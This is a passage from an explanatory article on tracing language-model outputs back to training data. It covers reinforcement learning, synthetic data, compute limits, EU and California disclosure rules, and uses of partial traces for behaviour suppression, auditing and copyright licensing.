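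Different stages of training can also contribute different parts of one answer. Pretraining probably taught the model Lincoln's number, while post-training on conversations taught it to give the number in reply to a question.

Reinforcement learning makes retrieval harder because there may be no text to retrieve. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a model always opens with "Great question!" because answers with that opening scored well, the cause is the scoring rule together with the model's own answers, which the developer may not have kept. Steerling-8B avoids this problem because its training stops before reinforcement learning, but many leading chatbots go through a lot of it.

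Mo and colleagues traced behaviour from a reinforcement learning stage by adding a dataset tag to its training examples, and the tag was right every time. However, the stage used a single dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and two methods that only compare texts also identified that dataset every time. The result shows that the tags survive reinforcement learning, but not that they can separate the effect of the rewards from the subject of the questions.

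Synthetic text in the training data increases redundancy and can hide where an error began. Of the 1.24 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's pretraining corpus, 498 billion (40%) are questions and answers that a language model generated from web documents. The corpus also includes real web text from the same collection, so a retrieved passage about Lincoln could be a machine's rewording of a page that is also in the index. Suppose the original page correctly says "16th" and the rewriting model changed it to "17th". A perfect trace would end at the synthetic passage, but the mistake came from the other model's parameters, and finding its source would require that model's training data. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about sources "growing to a second layer".

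Computation limits the strongest methods most. An index with as many bytes per token as Steerling-8B's would take up about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which a large company can easily store. The total size of the gradients grows with both the model and the data. For a model with a trillion parameters, the gradient of one passage could take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so any practical method has to compress it heavily or recalculate it for each search. Similarity search will therefore probably be practical for the largest models well before influence estimates are.

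### Who can look at the data

Outsiders can't trace the outputs of most leading models to their training data, because the developers keep that data secret. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute this to commercial interests, and note that studying where a model stores what it learned from a source requires access to both the parameters and the data. Many Chinese and some American developers publish only the parameters. The OLMo models are unusual in that anyone can download both the parameters and the data.

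Disclosure rules help only a little. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but they don't have to list individual documents. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets since January 2026.

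A summary of the training data might reveal that a model trained on Wikipedia, or that some of its data was synthetic. But a list of domains doesn't include the text itself, which people would need to search for "Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president" or calculate gradients. A developer could offer a search service without releasing the text, but outsiders would have to trust that its index was complete.

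### What a partial trace is good for

People who build these tools can fairly argue that most users don't need a full explanation. An engineer who wants to stop a behaviour needs something to change and a way to test whether the change worked. Ley and colleagues used a keyword filter to pick out 86 prototypes that favoured sexual vocabulary, of the 16,384 in their largest model, and suppressed them. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, a judge's average score for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.668 to 0.154. The quality score hardly moved (1.010 and 1.003). They didn't have to identify the documents responsible or explain the earlier layers.

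A developer who discovers a bad dataset after release could also use the dataset tags of Mo and colleagues to limit the damage while preparing a better fix. With a dataset's tag in front of the prompt, the model refused nearly every question from that dataset and almost none from the others.

An experiment may show that a change to the data helps and still leave open whether the reason for trying it was right, as Matlin and colleagues note in their list of attribution claims. They also point out that a model may learn nothing from a passage that an earlier model learned a great deal from, if it has already learned the same thing elsewhere. They therefore want researchers who use traces to choose training data to look for properties of influential data that can be tested on new text. They say they would be proved wrong if rules found through attribution failed to beat simpler filters on new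 data with the same total computation.

Auditors often need to know whether certain text was in the training data. An exact-match search of the complete data can answer that, regardless of how the text affected the model. Finding a hospital's patient records there is a problem for the hospital even if the records had no influence on any output.

Establishing whether a model reproduced a copyrighted passage largely involves comparing texts and showing that the passage was in the training data, for which a match is good evidence. Sharing licence fees among thousands of authors is much harder, and the choice of method determines who gets paid. In the example with 1,000 pages, a scheme based on leave-one-out scores would distribute 0.04% of the fact's value and leave the rest undistributed. A Shapley scheme would distribute all of it, in proportions that depend on whether the contributors are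 pages or owners. Wang and colleagues discuss what their scores imply for copyright in generative AI, and Ley and colleagues hope that later versions of PRISM will support licensing and royalties. Either method could supply the numbers, but courts or the parties to a licence would still have to decide what counts as one contribution.
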